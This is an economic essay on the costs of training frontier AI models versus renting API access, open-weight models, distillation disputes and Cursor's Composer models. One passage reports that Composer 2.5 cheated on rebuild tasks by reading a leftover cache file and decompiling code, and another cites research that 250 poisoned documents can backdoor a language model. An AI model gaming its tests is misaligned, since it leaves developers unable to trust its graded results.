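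These rules discourage independent training whatever the price of access. A company that obeys them has to find or pay for other training data, which raises C. A company that ignores them may save money but risks losing its supplier, which raises q. Anthropic's wording might cover a company whose engineers use Claude to write training software for a rival model, though this would be hard to detect.

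Enforcement depends on knowing what customers do in private. OpenAI could cite Musk's admission because he made it under oath, but most customers will never have to testify. OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX presumably deals with this problem, but the companies have published almost nothing about the new protections. It is therefore unclear whether SpaceX may use any of Grok Build's GPT-6 outputs to improve its own models.

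### Switching to another supplier

The usual reply to fears of hold-up is that customers can switch because several laboratories sell comparable models. Cursor's experience supports this. Tom's Guide reports that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the traffic to models on Cursor, while Engadget gives the figure as 5% of customers. Truell had reason to play down the loss, but users could still choose Claude, Cursor's own models or others. Tunguz reports that Anthropic raised Cursor's allocation of Claude on the day of the announcement.

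A rough calculation shows how much this protects Cursor. If 5% of its $2 billion revenue depended on OpenAI's models, $100 million a year would be at stake. If four in five of the customers behind that revenue chose another model, Cursor would lose $20 million a year, which gives it little reason to spend $1 billion developing a replacement. Losing Claude might cost much more.

Keeping a second supplier ready also costs much less than training a model. In the earlier example, losing access would cost the company $300 million, and a 10% yearly risk gave an expected loss of $57 million over two years. Suppose that for $10 million a year the company can test its product on a second model and keep both connections working, and that this reduces the loss from a cut-off to $60 million. Over two years, it would spend $20 million to lower its expected loss by about $46 million, to about $11 million.

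The second supplier must be good enough at the customer's particular task, and the customer must have tested it before needing it. Companies that make coding tools are unusually well prepared, because their users expect to change models whenever they like. Tunguz contrasts them with Salesforce, which made Claude the default model in its customer-management software and in Slack. A business that buys such a product may be unable to choose the model, and so depends on the software company's agreement with the laboratory.

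A replacement supplier also needs spare chips. Anthropic could easily take on a twentieth of Cursor's traffic, but during the 2026 shortage, a company that lost its main supplier might not have found another able to handle all its traffic at short notice.

Having two suppliers protects a customer best when they are unlikely to withdraw for the same reason. If each has a 10% chance of cutting the customer off in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. If the same event would make both withdraw, the chance is 10%. A quarrel like the one between Musk and OpenAI affects one supplier, but an American export order could affect every American laboratory. A company that makes coding applications competes with nearly all of its possible suppliers, so they may share a reason to cut it off. After any of these events, the company could keep using an open-weight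 model it had already downloaded, provided it could get the chips to run it.

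## Open weights and distillation as cheaper routes to an own model

A company that wants a model no supplier can withdraw can get one without paying for a frontier training run. It can download a model that another developer has pre-trained, or it can use distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Free weights, like cheap API access, remove much of the reason to pre-train. Distillation makes it cheaper to train a model that follows the leaders, so API access helps independent developers who use this method.

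### How open weights cap the price of access

Any company with servers can run an open-weight model and charge others to use it. The Manhattan Institute's policy paper *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and smaller specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks among the hosts. Competition among them pushes prices toward the cost of computing, since none has to recover the cost of training.

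A laboratory with a closed model can charge more than these hosts only if its model is better or its customers find it hard to leave. The application company from the earlier example needs 100 trillion tokens over two years and can rent a closed model at $10 per million. Suppose an open-weight model costs $20 million to adapt and $3 per million tokens to run, and its lower quality costs the company another $2 per million.

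| Route | Development or adaptation | API bill or running cost | Value lost to lower quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | None | $1,000 million | None | $1,000 million |
| Train an equal model | $1,000 million | $300 million | None | $1,300 million |
| Adapt an open-weight model | $20 million | $300 million | $200 million | $520 million |

To keep this customer, the lab would have to cut its price to about $5.20 per million tokens, or slightly above that if switching is expensive. It may have to offer the same price to customers who have never downloaded a model.

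The open-weight model also changes the case for training. When the alternative was renting at $10, training made sense if control was worth more than $300 million. Now it has to be worth $780 million more than whatever control the company gets from the downloaded weights. Let A be the full cost of the open-weight route, including lost quality, and K₀ the value of the control it gives. Training beats that route when

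K − K₀ + A > C.

As long as the API bill, P, is greater than A − K₀, the company's best alternative to training is the open-weight model, and a further cut in API prices doesn't affect its decision whether to train. Free weights may therefore cause some of the discouragement that people attribute to cheap API access.

K₀ is likely to be a large part of K, because a company with its own copy of a model no longer depends on the developer. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry statement published by Nvidia, emphasizes that this protects companies from being locked into one provider, though Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models.

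A company that downloads a model's weights cannot choose what went into pre-training. The Manhattan Institute's paper cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute which found that as few as 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden backdoor in a language model. It adds that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. A defence ministry might pay a great deal to rule out such a backdoor, but most companies would rather use a slightly weaker model from a developer they trust.

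According to the Manhattan Institute, some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. This is the best sign that open weights displace pre-training, because the developers had the skill to adapt very large models and a reason to want their own, yet left the most expensive stage to someone else.

### A lag of about four months

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard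 for web-interface coding.

One leaderboard covers one skill, and a developer can tune a model to do well on known tests. Epoch AI suspects that models trained on other models' outputs are particularly prone to this, so the lag may be longer in ordinary work than on benchmarks.

Even so, a short lag between closed and open-weight models makes waiting attractive. If the final training run takes three months, an outside actor that starts now would match today's best closed model only about a month before an equivalent open-weight model appeared. This estimate excludes the time needed for experiments before the run. An actor has little reason to start unless it values those few weeks very highly or expects the free releases to stop.

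### The House inquiry into Chinese open-weight models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In April 2026, two Republican-led committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, began investigating why American companies use them. The committees published their findings on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They obtained documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted federal agencies, academics, security executives and frontier AI developers, whose own models compete with the Chinese ones.

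The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees' letters to Airbnb and DoorDash cited public accounts of those companies' use of Chinese models, so the cases show why some companies chose Chinese models but not how many did.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company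 had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

All three said they choose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility, according to Uren (2026), who analysed the findings for Lawfare. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". Nothing suggests that Airbnb or DoorDash would otherwise have pre-trained a frontier model, so in their case open weights took business from API sellers rather than replacing a training programme.

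DoorDash also estimated that replacing one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. A company can thus depend on an open-weight model much as it would on an API, although the model's developer can't decide when the company has to stop using it. Anysphere has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That risk comes from governments, and owning a copy of the weights doesn't protect a company from a law that forbids using them.

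The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. They did not work out what it costs a company to run an open-weight model itself. Thirty times is also near the top of the range. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%*, reports that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading offerings from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the American models cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. She also gives prices per million input tokens of $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a ratio of 36. But DeepSeek V4 Flash is a budget model, and a customer that needs GPT-5.5's abilities can't save the whole difference.

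### What router data omit

The most quoted figures on market share come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to Park, Chinese models' share of companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from an average of 4.5% in the first half of 2025 to a weekly peak of 46% by the middle of 2026.

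OpenRouter doesn't record what companies run on their own machines, such as Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day, so the committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But OpenRouter also misses customers who buy directly from a closed laboratory, and Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't do so through OpenRouter. People who use a router to compare prices may also be unusually willing to switch to a cheap model.

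OpenRouter's data omits use bought directly from closed laboratories, which makes the open-weight share look too high, and open-weight models that companies run privately, which makes it look too low. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Suppose OpenRouter carries 100 units of use, 60 of them on open-weight models, and customers buy another 900 units directly from closed laboratories. The open-weight share of all use would be 22% (260 of 1,200 units) if companies privately run 200 units of open-weight models, and 69% (2,060 of 3,000) if they run 2,000.

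Open-weight models can have a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue. If closed models cost ten times as much per token, open-weight models with 60% of the tokens account for only 13% of revenue, and at thirty times as much, less than 5%. A laboratory deciding whether to pay for another training run cares about revenue, though it may worry that losing cheap usage now will mean losing customers later.

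Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to February 2026, and American ones made up 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute. Downloads are only a partial measure of use, because an engineer who downloads a model out of curiosity counts the same as one who downloads it to serve a million customers.

### How outputs become training data

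To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions and tasks and has a stronger model, the teacher, answer them. The developer filters out poor answers, for instance by running code or checking arithmetic, then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining ones. This training uses the same kind of weight adjustment as pre-training. In the original sense of the term, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, so Epoch AI calls the common use of the word inaccurate.

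Distillation spares a developer the expense of hiring people to write out solutions to thousands of hard problems, because a teacher model can supply them, with the intermediate steps, for the price of the tokens. Many laboratories distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Apple used Gemini's outputs in this way under its agreement with Google.

Tokens for distillation cost little compared with a training run. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000 and 100 billion would cost $5 million. The final training run of a frontier model costs at least $0.8 billion by the earlier estimate.

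Selling access affects both sides of the condition K + P > C. It gives an outside actor something to rent in place of a model of its own, and it lowers C, the cost of training one. The price matters far more to the first effect. If access falls from $10 to $5 per million tokens, a company that uses 100 trillion tokens spends $500 million less on renting, while a developer that needs 100 billion tokens of training data saves $500,000. A price cut therefore still favours renting. The follower benefits from a strong model being on sale at all, and from the seller permitting, or failing to prevent, training on its outputs.

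### Allegations against Chinese developers

Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs, and it has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so. A White House memo in April 2026 also described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract American capabilities, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. The National Security Agency and other agencies issued their own warning in September. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs.

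Replies in the Chinese press have focused mainly on the motive for the House inquiry. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts described the inquiry as an attempt to curb the adoption of Chinese models and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They may be right about the inquiry, but this does not address the accusation about Claude. The House committees accept that distillation can be a legitimate way to develop AI. In their release, reproduced in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, they object to fraudulent accounts, evasion of access controls and breaches of the seller's terms.

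The committees' third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Yet pre-training datasets run to trillions of tokens, so 100 billion tokens from Claude could be only a small part of the data used to train a model as large as Kimi K3. They could still matter a good deal in post-training, where developers use much less data. The committees also found that American data-labelling companies were supplying training data to Chinese developers, which is another explanation for part of the progress.

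### How much distillation helps

An Epoch AI essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't catch up, but it treats distillation as their most promising option. Its evidence includes tests of DeepSeek-R1 and of Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The tests are AIME and MATH (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

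| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came within ten points of its teacher on AIME, GPQA and MATH. Smaller students lost much more on AIME and GPQA than on MATH. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. The difference between these estimates suggests that neither test measures general ability very well.

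Broader comparisons show smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not ten. A developer that wants only one narrow capability can save much more.

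A saving of that size on the final run reduces the total budget by a smaller proportion. The earlier estimate for an outside actor was $0.8 billion for the final run, $0.8 billion for experiments and $0.2 billion for staff. If distillation cut the cost of the final run to a third and left the other costs unchanged, the total would fall from $1.8 billion to about $1.3 billion. The student model also needs reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, and a developer has to build the tasks and pay for the computing.

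The student models in the table started as Qwen models, so Alibaba had already paid for their pre-training before they were trained on R1's outputs. A company that trains a free open-weight model on a teacher model's outputs can get a capable model for a few million dollars, but it is not an independent frontier developer, because it relies on one laboratory for the base model and another for the training examples.

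### Imitation and the leader's return

A closed laboratory recovers its training costs from what customers will pay for its advantage over the alternatives. A simple model shows how a free competitor changes this. Let f(x) be the value per day, to each of n identical customers, of a model that cost x to train. The best open-weight model cost x and is free. One company sells a closed model that cost y, which is more than x. Ignoring the cost of serving customers, it can charge f(y) − f(x) a day, and over m days it earns

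nm[f(y) − f(x)].

A better open model lowers this revenue but need not weaken the incentive to improve. If the company upgrades to a model that cost z, its extra revenue is nm[f(z) − f(y)]. This doesn't depend on x, because the free model reduces the company's revenue by the same amount whether or not it upgrades.

That changes once people expect the free model to improve. Say the open model stays at x for k days and then jumps to x′, which is better than the company's present model but worse than the upgrade. A company that stands still earns nothing after day k. One that upgrades gains

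nk[f(z) − f(y)] + n(m − k)[f(z) − f(x′)]

compared with standing still. This is less than before, because for the remaining days customers compare the upgrade with x′ instead of y.

Suppose a company has a million customers who value the first open model at $1 a day, the company's present closed model at $2, the improved open model at $3 and the company's upgrade at $4. Over 360 days, the upgrade brings in an extra $720 million if the open model never improves, and only $480 million if it improves after 120 days. In the second case, the company would abandon an upgrade that cost $600 million.

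The economic model's weakest point is its assumption of a single closed developer. Two closed laboratories with equal models would undercut each other until neither could charge above cost, with or without open weights. If a second closed model is better than every open one, it limits what the leader can charge, and the weaker open models may have no effect on the leader. Laboratories avoid this price competition partly because their models are good at different things, which gives each something like a monopoly over its speciality.

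The model also does not account for a laboratory's need to stay in business. A laboratory that would lose its revenue to imitators in four months may feel it has to train a successor, while one with a comfortable lead might wait. Founders who are sure of success may disregard the threat of imitation altogether. Imitation could then lead laboratories to train new models sooner for a while, until investors became unwilling to fund them.

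Distillation lets followers use the leader's released model to train their own. The faster others imitate the model, the less time the leader has to earn back its costs. If the leader had to recover $1.8 billion in the four months before an open-weight equivalent arrived, it would need about $15 million a day after running costs, or twice that if the lag were two months. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $25 billion early in 2026, which is nearly $70 million a day. A newcomer with no customers would find $15 million a day very hard to reach. Fast imitation therefore deters new entrants more than it deters laboratories already selling frontier models.

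Leaders' behaviour so far fits this. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year while the lag was four months, although it might have grown faster with better protection from imitators. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined 179 AI companies that had urged the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Several of those four also sell cloud computing, so they may have reason to oppose restrictions even if imitation harms their model businesses.

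Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism", and argued that frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, needs enormous capital. Coin Center, an American advocacy group, replies in *America Should Out-Open China* that the internet also needed vast investment in cables and data centres, and that free software such as Linux ran on top of it. But cable owners could charge for access, and nobody could copy the cables. Model weights are the expensive part of the AI industry, and others can copy them, so Ball's worry about investment is more reasonable than the Linux comparison suggests.

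### If developers stop publishing or selling

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Airbnb could therefore keep using its present Qwen model to summarise support cases for years. But if all open releases stopped today, open models' four-month lag behind the frontier would grow to sixteen months in a year, and more users would find the quality loss greater than the saving.

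Continued open-weight releases depend on a fairly small number of developers, and they change their minds. Epoch AI reports that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba showed signs of moving toward closed models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024. Meta then reportedly turned toward closed ones, but by April 2026 it planned to offer open versions eventually.

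Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release open weights. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*, the attention helps start-ups attract investment and staff, and Alibaba may win cloud business from Qwen users. It is less clear that these benefits cover the cost of training. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study of four Chinese model families, calls the long-term viability of these strategies uncertain. The House committees report heavy losses at leading Chinese developers, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover. They also report new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

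Governments may end open-weight releases first. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also warned of AI's rapid advance. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. He also expected Washington to protect investment in American frontier models by putting some Chinese companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions.

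American developers could fill the gap. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published weights, but Uren considers their models worse than the Chinese ones. The House committees want a national programme that would give open-weight developers public computing and lawful access to frontier models for training, which would in effect license them to distil those models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories that release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule be exempt from some antitrust rules, so that they can cooperate on security. Laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, so they might want a lot in return for releasing weights.

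Distillation would still be possible if open releases ended, as long as laboratories sold access to strong models, because it is hard to sell a model's answers while keeping them from every customer who might train on them. Laboratories can restrict their best models to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that followers have to distill from an older model. This protects the laboratory's lead but gives up revenue from everyone else, so it makes most sense for a short time after a model is finished.

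The two routes also depend on each other. If Chinese developers rely as heavily on the outputs of American models as the House committees believe, restricting access to those outputs would slow the development of the open-weight models that American companies download. Without open weights, a company distilling a model would have to pre-train the student itself. An outside actor that lost both routes would face a higher C, and free models would no longer hold down closed laboratories' prices. A few rich companies might then find pre-training worthwhile, but Airbnb and DoorDash would most likely go back to paying for an API.

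## How application companies come to train specialised models

Airbnb and DoorDash use models that other companies pre-trained, and a travel site or a delivery service has little reason to do more. But Cursor, which launched its first coding assistant in 2023 according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026), was helping to train a frontier model three years later. Cheap API access let the company build a business without training models at first, and that business later gave it reasons to train them.

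### The division of labour

In *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), the economist George Stigler explained why growing industries split into more specialised firms. Some of a firm's functions get cheaper per unit as the firm does more of them. In a small industry, each firm has to perform these functions itself, on too small a scale. Once the industry is large enough, a separate company can perform such a function for all the firms and charge each one less than it used to spend.

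Nearly all the cost of general pre-training comes before the model is first used. If ten application companies each trained a general model for $1 billion, they would spend $10 billion in total. A laboratory that trained one model and served all ten would need to recover only $100 million from each, plus running costs. The application companies could then spend their money on data, design and finding customers. Many would never have started if they had needed $1 billion first.

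Stigler also pointed out that even a specialist without competitors cannot charge customers more than it would cost them to perform the function themselves. For a new application company, that limit is far above any price a laboratory would ask. The limit falls as the company grows and can spread the cost of its own model over more use.

The chip industry divides its work in a similar way. Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips and pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, in factories that cost many billions of dollars each. AMD used to make its own chips but spun off its factories in 2009. None of the three has since moved into manufacturing, although Nvidia could afford to. One reason may be that TSMC sells no chips of its own, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents to the same programmers as Cursor. Chip designers also learn little about manufacturing from selling chips, while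 an application company can use records from its AI product to help train a model.

### What changes when a product succeeds

An application company that relies on other companies' models pays those suppliers more as its usage grows. IDC points out that Cursor's revenue could grow faster than its margins improved, because each additional request went through the same expensive APIs.

Heavy use also makes small improvements in a model more valuable. In the earlier example, a company that needed 100 trillion tokens could adapt an open-weight model for $20 million, but the model's lower quality cost it $200 million. If another $80 million of training halved that loss, the company would gain $20 million overall. A company that needed a tenth as many tokens would save only $10 million from the same training, so it should leave the model as it is.

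Meanwhile, the product collects records of real work. A coding tool can log what the programmer asked for, which files the agent changed and whether the programmer kept the result. Cursor has given users trial versions of Composer, its own coding model, used their reactions to train it and released improved versions several times a day. A laboratory that sells API access sees the text going in and out but may never learn whether the customer used the answer.

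A company with a narrow product also has fewer kinds of quality to measure. A coding company mostly needs to know whether the program works, while the developer of a general model has to worry about chemistry, law and poetry. Software can often check whether a program works by running tests, which matters because reinforcement learning needs enormous numbers of graded attempts. For legal work, if a lawyer had to read every attempt, the grading could cost more than the computing.

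*The Training Imperative*, a blog post about AI start-ups, describes these changes as a sequence. A company starts with an API to find customers and collect data, fine-tunes small models for particular features, then trains its own model. The post suggested that Cursor could do this with its records of programmers' work, and Cursor soon did. It also predicts that "every serious AI company" will eventually train models, on the grounds that the work gets easier every month. That fairly describes adapting an existing model, but the cost of training a frontier model has been rising.

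### From outside models to Composer 2.5

Cursor's early models did small jobs, such as completing the line a programmer was typing. In *Composer*, the October 2025 announcement of its first agent model, Cursor explained that while developing that feature it had found that programmers often wanted the smartest model that could still keep up with them. Cursor trained Composer by reinforcement learning, with the same search and editing tools the model would have in the product. It claimed that Composer generated text four times as fast as similarly capable models, but acknowledged that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed better.

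Willison tried Cursor's Composer model and found no way to access it through an API. Composer could take business from the companies that supply Cursor with models, but other application companies could not buy access to it.

Cursor then scaled up the reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it chose Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 as the base after testing how much candidate models knew about coding, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and whether they could keep track of changing information. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement, and a co-founder admitted this was a mistake after Moonshot employees identified the model.

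Cursor first put Kimi through continued pre-training, in which the model kept learning to predict the next token, now mostly in code. This gave it more knowledge of programming. Reinforcement learning then taught it to use that knowledge in long jobs. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training adjusted its weights to make the better attempts more likely. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and penalised bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Another penalty discouraged long work on easy requests while leaving the model room to persist with hard ones.

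The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a smaller Qwen model received three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code then earned higher rewards. In Composer 2 itself, reinforcement learning raised both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. The model was therefore probably learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve.

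The combined gain over Kimi K2.5 depended a good deal on the test:

| Test, run with Cursor's tools | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |

Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual using its own set-up, and measured against that score, Cursor's gain would be less than one point. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work. Its requests are short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public tests based on reported bugs. CursorBench may well be closer to what Cursor's customers do. It also resembles the conditions in which Cursor trained the model, so part of the 25-point gain probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools. Cursor's customers benefit from that familiarity, but that part of the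 gain is weak evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

Composer 2.5 followed in May with the same base and 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests grade the result. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering the missing information from a leftover cache file and once by decompiling other code to reconstruct what it needed. Cursor also corrected single mistakes in very long jobs by inserting a hint where the model went wrong, then training the model to behave as if it had seen the hint.

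### Composer 2.5 against general models

Composer 2.5 came very close to the leading general models of May 2026 in Cursor's own figures. It also ranked near the top in independent tests, though a little further behind the leaders.

| Test | Who ran it | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at highest effort | Cursor | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at default effort | Cursor | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
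| SWE-bench Multilingual | Each developer, for its own model | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Each developer, for its own model | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| Coding Agent Index, rivals at highest effort | Independent testers | 62 | 66 | 65 |

The last row comes from *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In its tests, Composer 2.5 in fast mode cost an average of $0.44 per task, against $4.10 for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and $4.82 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives slightly different figures from the same index, with scores of 63, 67 and 65 and a cost of $4.14 for Claude Code.

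The rivals ran at maximum effort, which uses many tokens for a small gain, so a typical customer would save less than the tenfold difference in cost suggests. But DeepLearning.AI reports that Composer 2.5 scored higher than both rivals at lower effort settings, and higher than the same models running inside Cursor. The index compares products that each combine a model with its own tools, and Cursor had trained its model and tools to work together.

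These figures are also prices charged to users, so the tenfold difference does not show that specialisation makes a model ten times cheaper to run. Cursor can sell Composer at close to its running cost, or below it, while Anthropic's price has to help pay for pre-training and future models.

The better buy depends on how much a failure costs. If the index were simply a success rate, Opus 4.7 would succeed on four more tasks in every hundred than Composer and cost $366 more per hundred tasks. The extra expense would be worthwhile if each failure cost more than about $90 in a programmer's lost time. A company might use Composer for routine work and rent a general model for jobs where mistakes are expensive.

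Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an introduction to a podcast with one of Composer's developers, attributes Composer's efficiency to specialisation. It argues that a model's weights have limited capacity, so a model that uses all of it for software engineering can be smaller and just as capable in that field. A Cursor co-founder similarly told Bloomberg that Composer 2's narrow focus made a smaller model possible, one that "won't help you do your taxes". Yet Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K2.5. Specialisation made a model of that size better at coding, and Cursor thinks Composer 2 is smaller than the closed models it competes with.

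### Companies outside coding

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, pre-trained its own specialised model. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training dataset that was slightly more than half financial text. The model did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 about two weeks before the paper appeared, and Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) later compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a test of conversational questions about company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations.

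Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with OpenAI on a custom model for American case law. OpenAI announced in April 2024 that, 97% of the time, lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's. But in *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings* (2025), Harvey reported that on its own legal benchmark, seven general models now beat the system it had originally tested less than a year before. It began to offer models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI's. The two announcements may concern different systems, so it is unclear how long the custom model's lead lasted.

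Character.AI went from pre-training its own models to adapting free ones. It had plenty of users and records of their conversations, but there is no test for whether a simulated celebrity gave the right answer, and a slightly worse model may be just as entertaining. The company therefore had less to gain than Cursor from keeping its own model, and it also had less money and fewer researchers.

A specialised model needs heavy use to recover its training cost. Airbnb's Qwen models handle roughly 330,000 exchanges and cases a day. If each used 2,000 tokens, the models would process about 240 billion tokens a year, which would cost $2.4 million at $10 per million tokens. That much use can justify a little fine-tuning, but Airbnb could not recover the tens of millions of dollars that a model like Composer might cost. Cursor's product consumes far more tokens because its agents read and rewrite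 whole programs.

### Whether product data give a lasting advantage

People often take the Bloomberg comparison as a warning against specialised models, because a much larger general model soon did better at most of the tasks the specialised model was built for. DeepLearning.AI observes that specialised coding models have also become less common as general ones have captured the market. A general model can get better at law or coding because its developer improved its reasoning, even if the developer has no special interest in either field.

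Cursor avoided Bloomberg's problem by starting from a recent general model. When a better open-weight model appears, Cursor can apply its data and methods to that one, whereas Bloomberg would have had to pre-train again. A company that specialises this way benefits from progress in general models as long as someone keeps publishing their weights.

The advantage still needs constant renewal. Cursor replaced Composer 2 after two months. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about the general model it trained with SpaceX, explains that problems which once required long reasoning become routine, and that the model then has nothing left to learn from existing tasks. Old records of programmers' work presumably lose value in the same way.

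Cursor has also relied increasingly on tasks it creates itself. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified problems, and groups of agents built the software environments for practising them. A laboratory with no coding customers could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI already collect records much like Cursor's from their many coding customers, through Claude Code and Codex.

Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of its data to Grok 4.5, so that model and its successors provide the best evidence of what product data can do at the frontier. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares the latest version, from autumn 2026, with two general models. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Fable led Grok by more on long command-line tasks (57.9% to 37.6%), while all three models scored between 70% and 73% on another software test.

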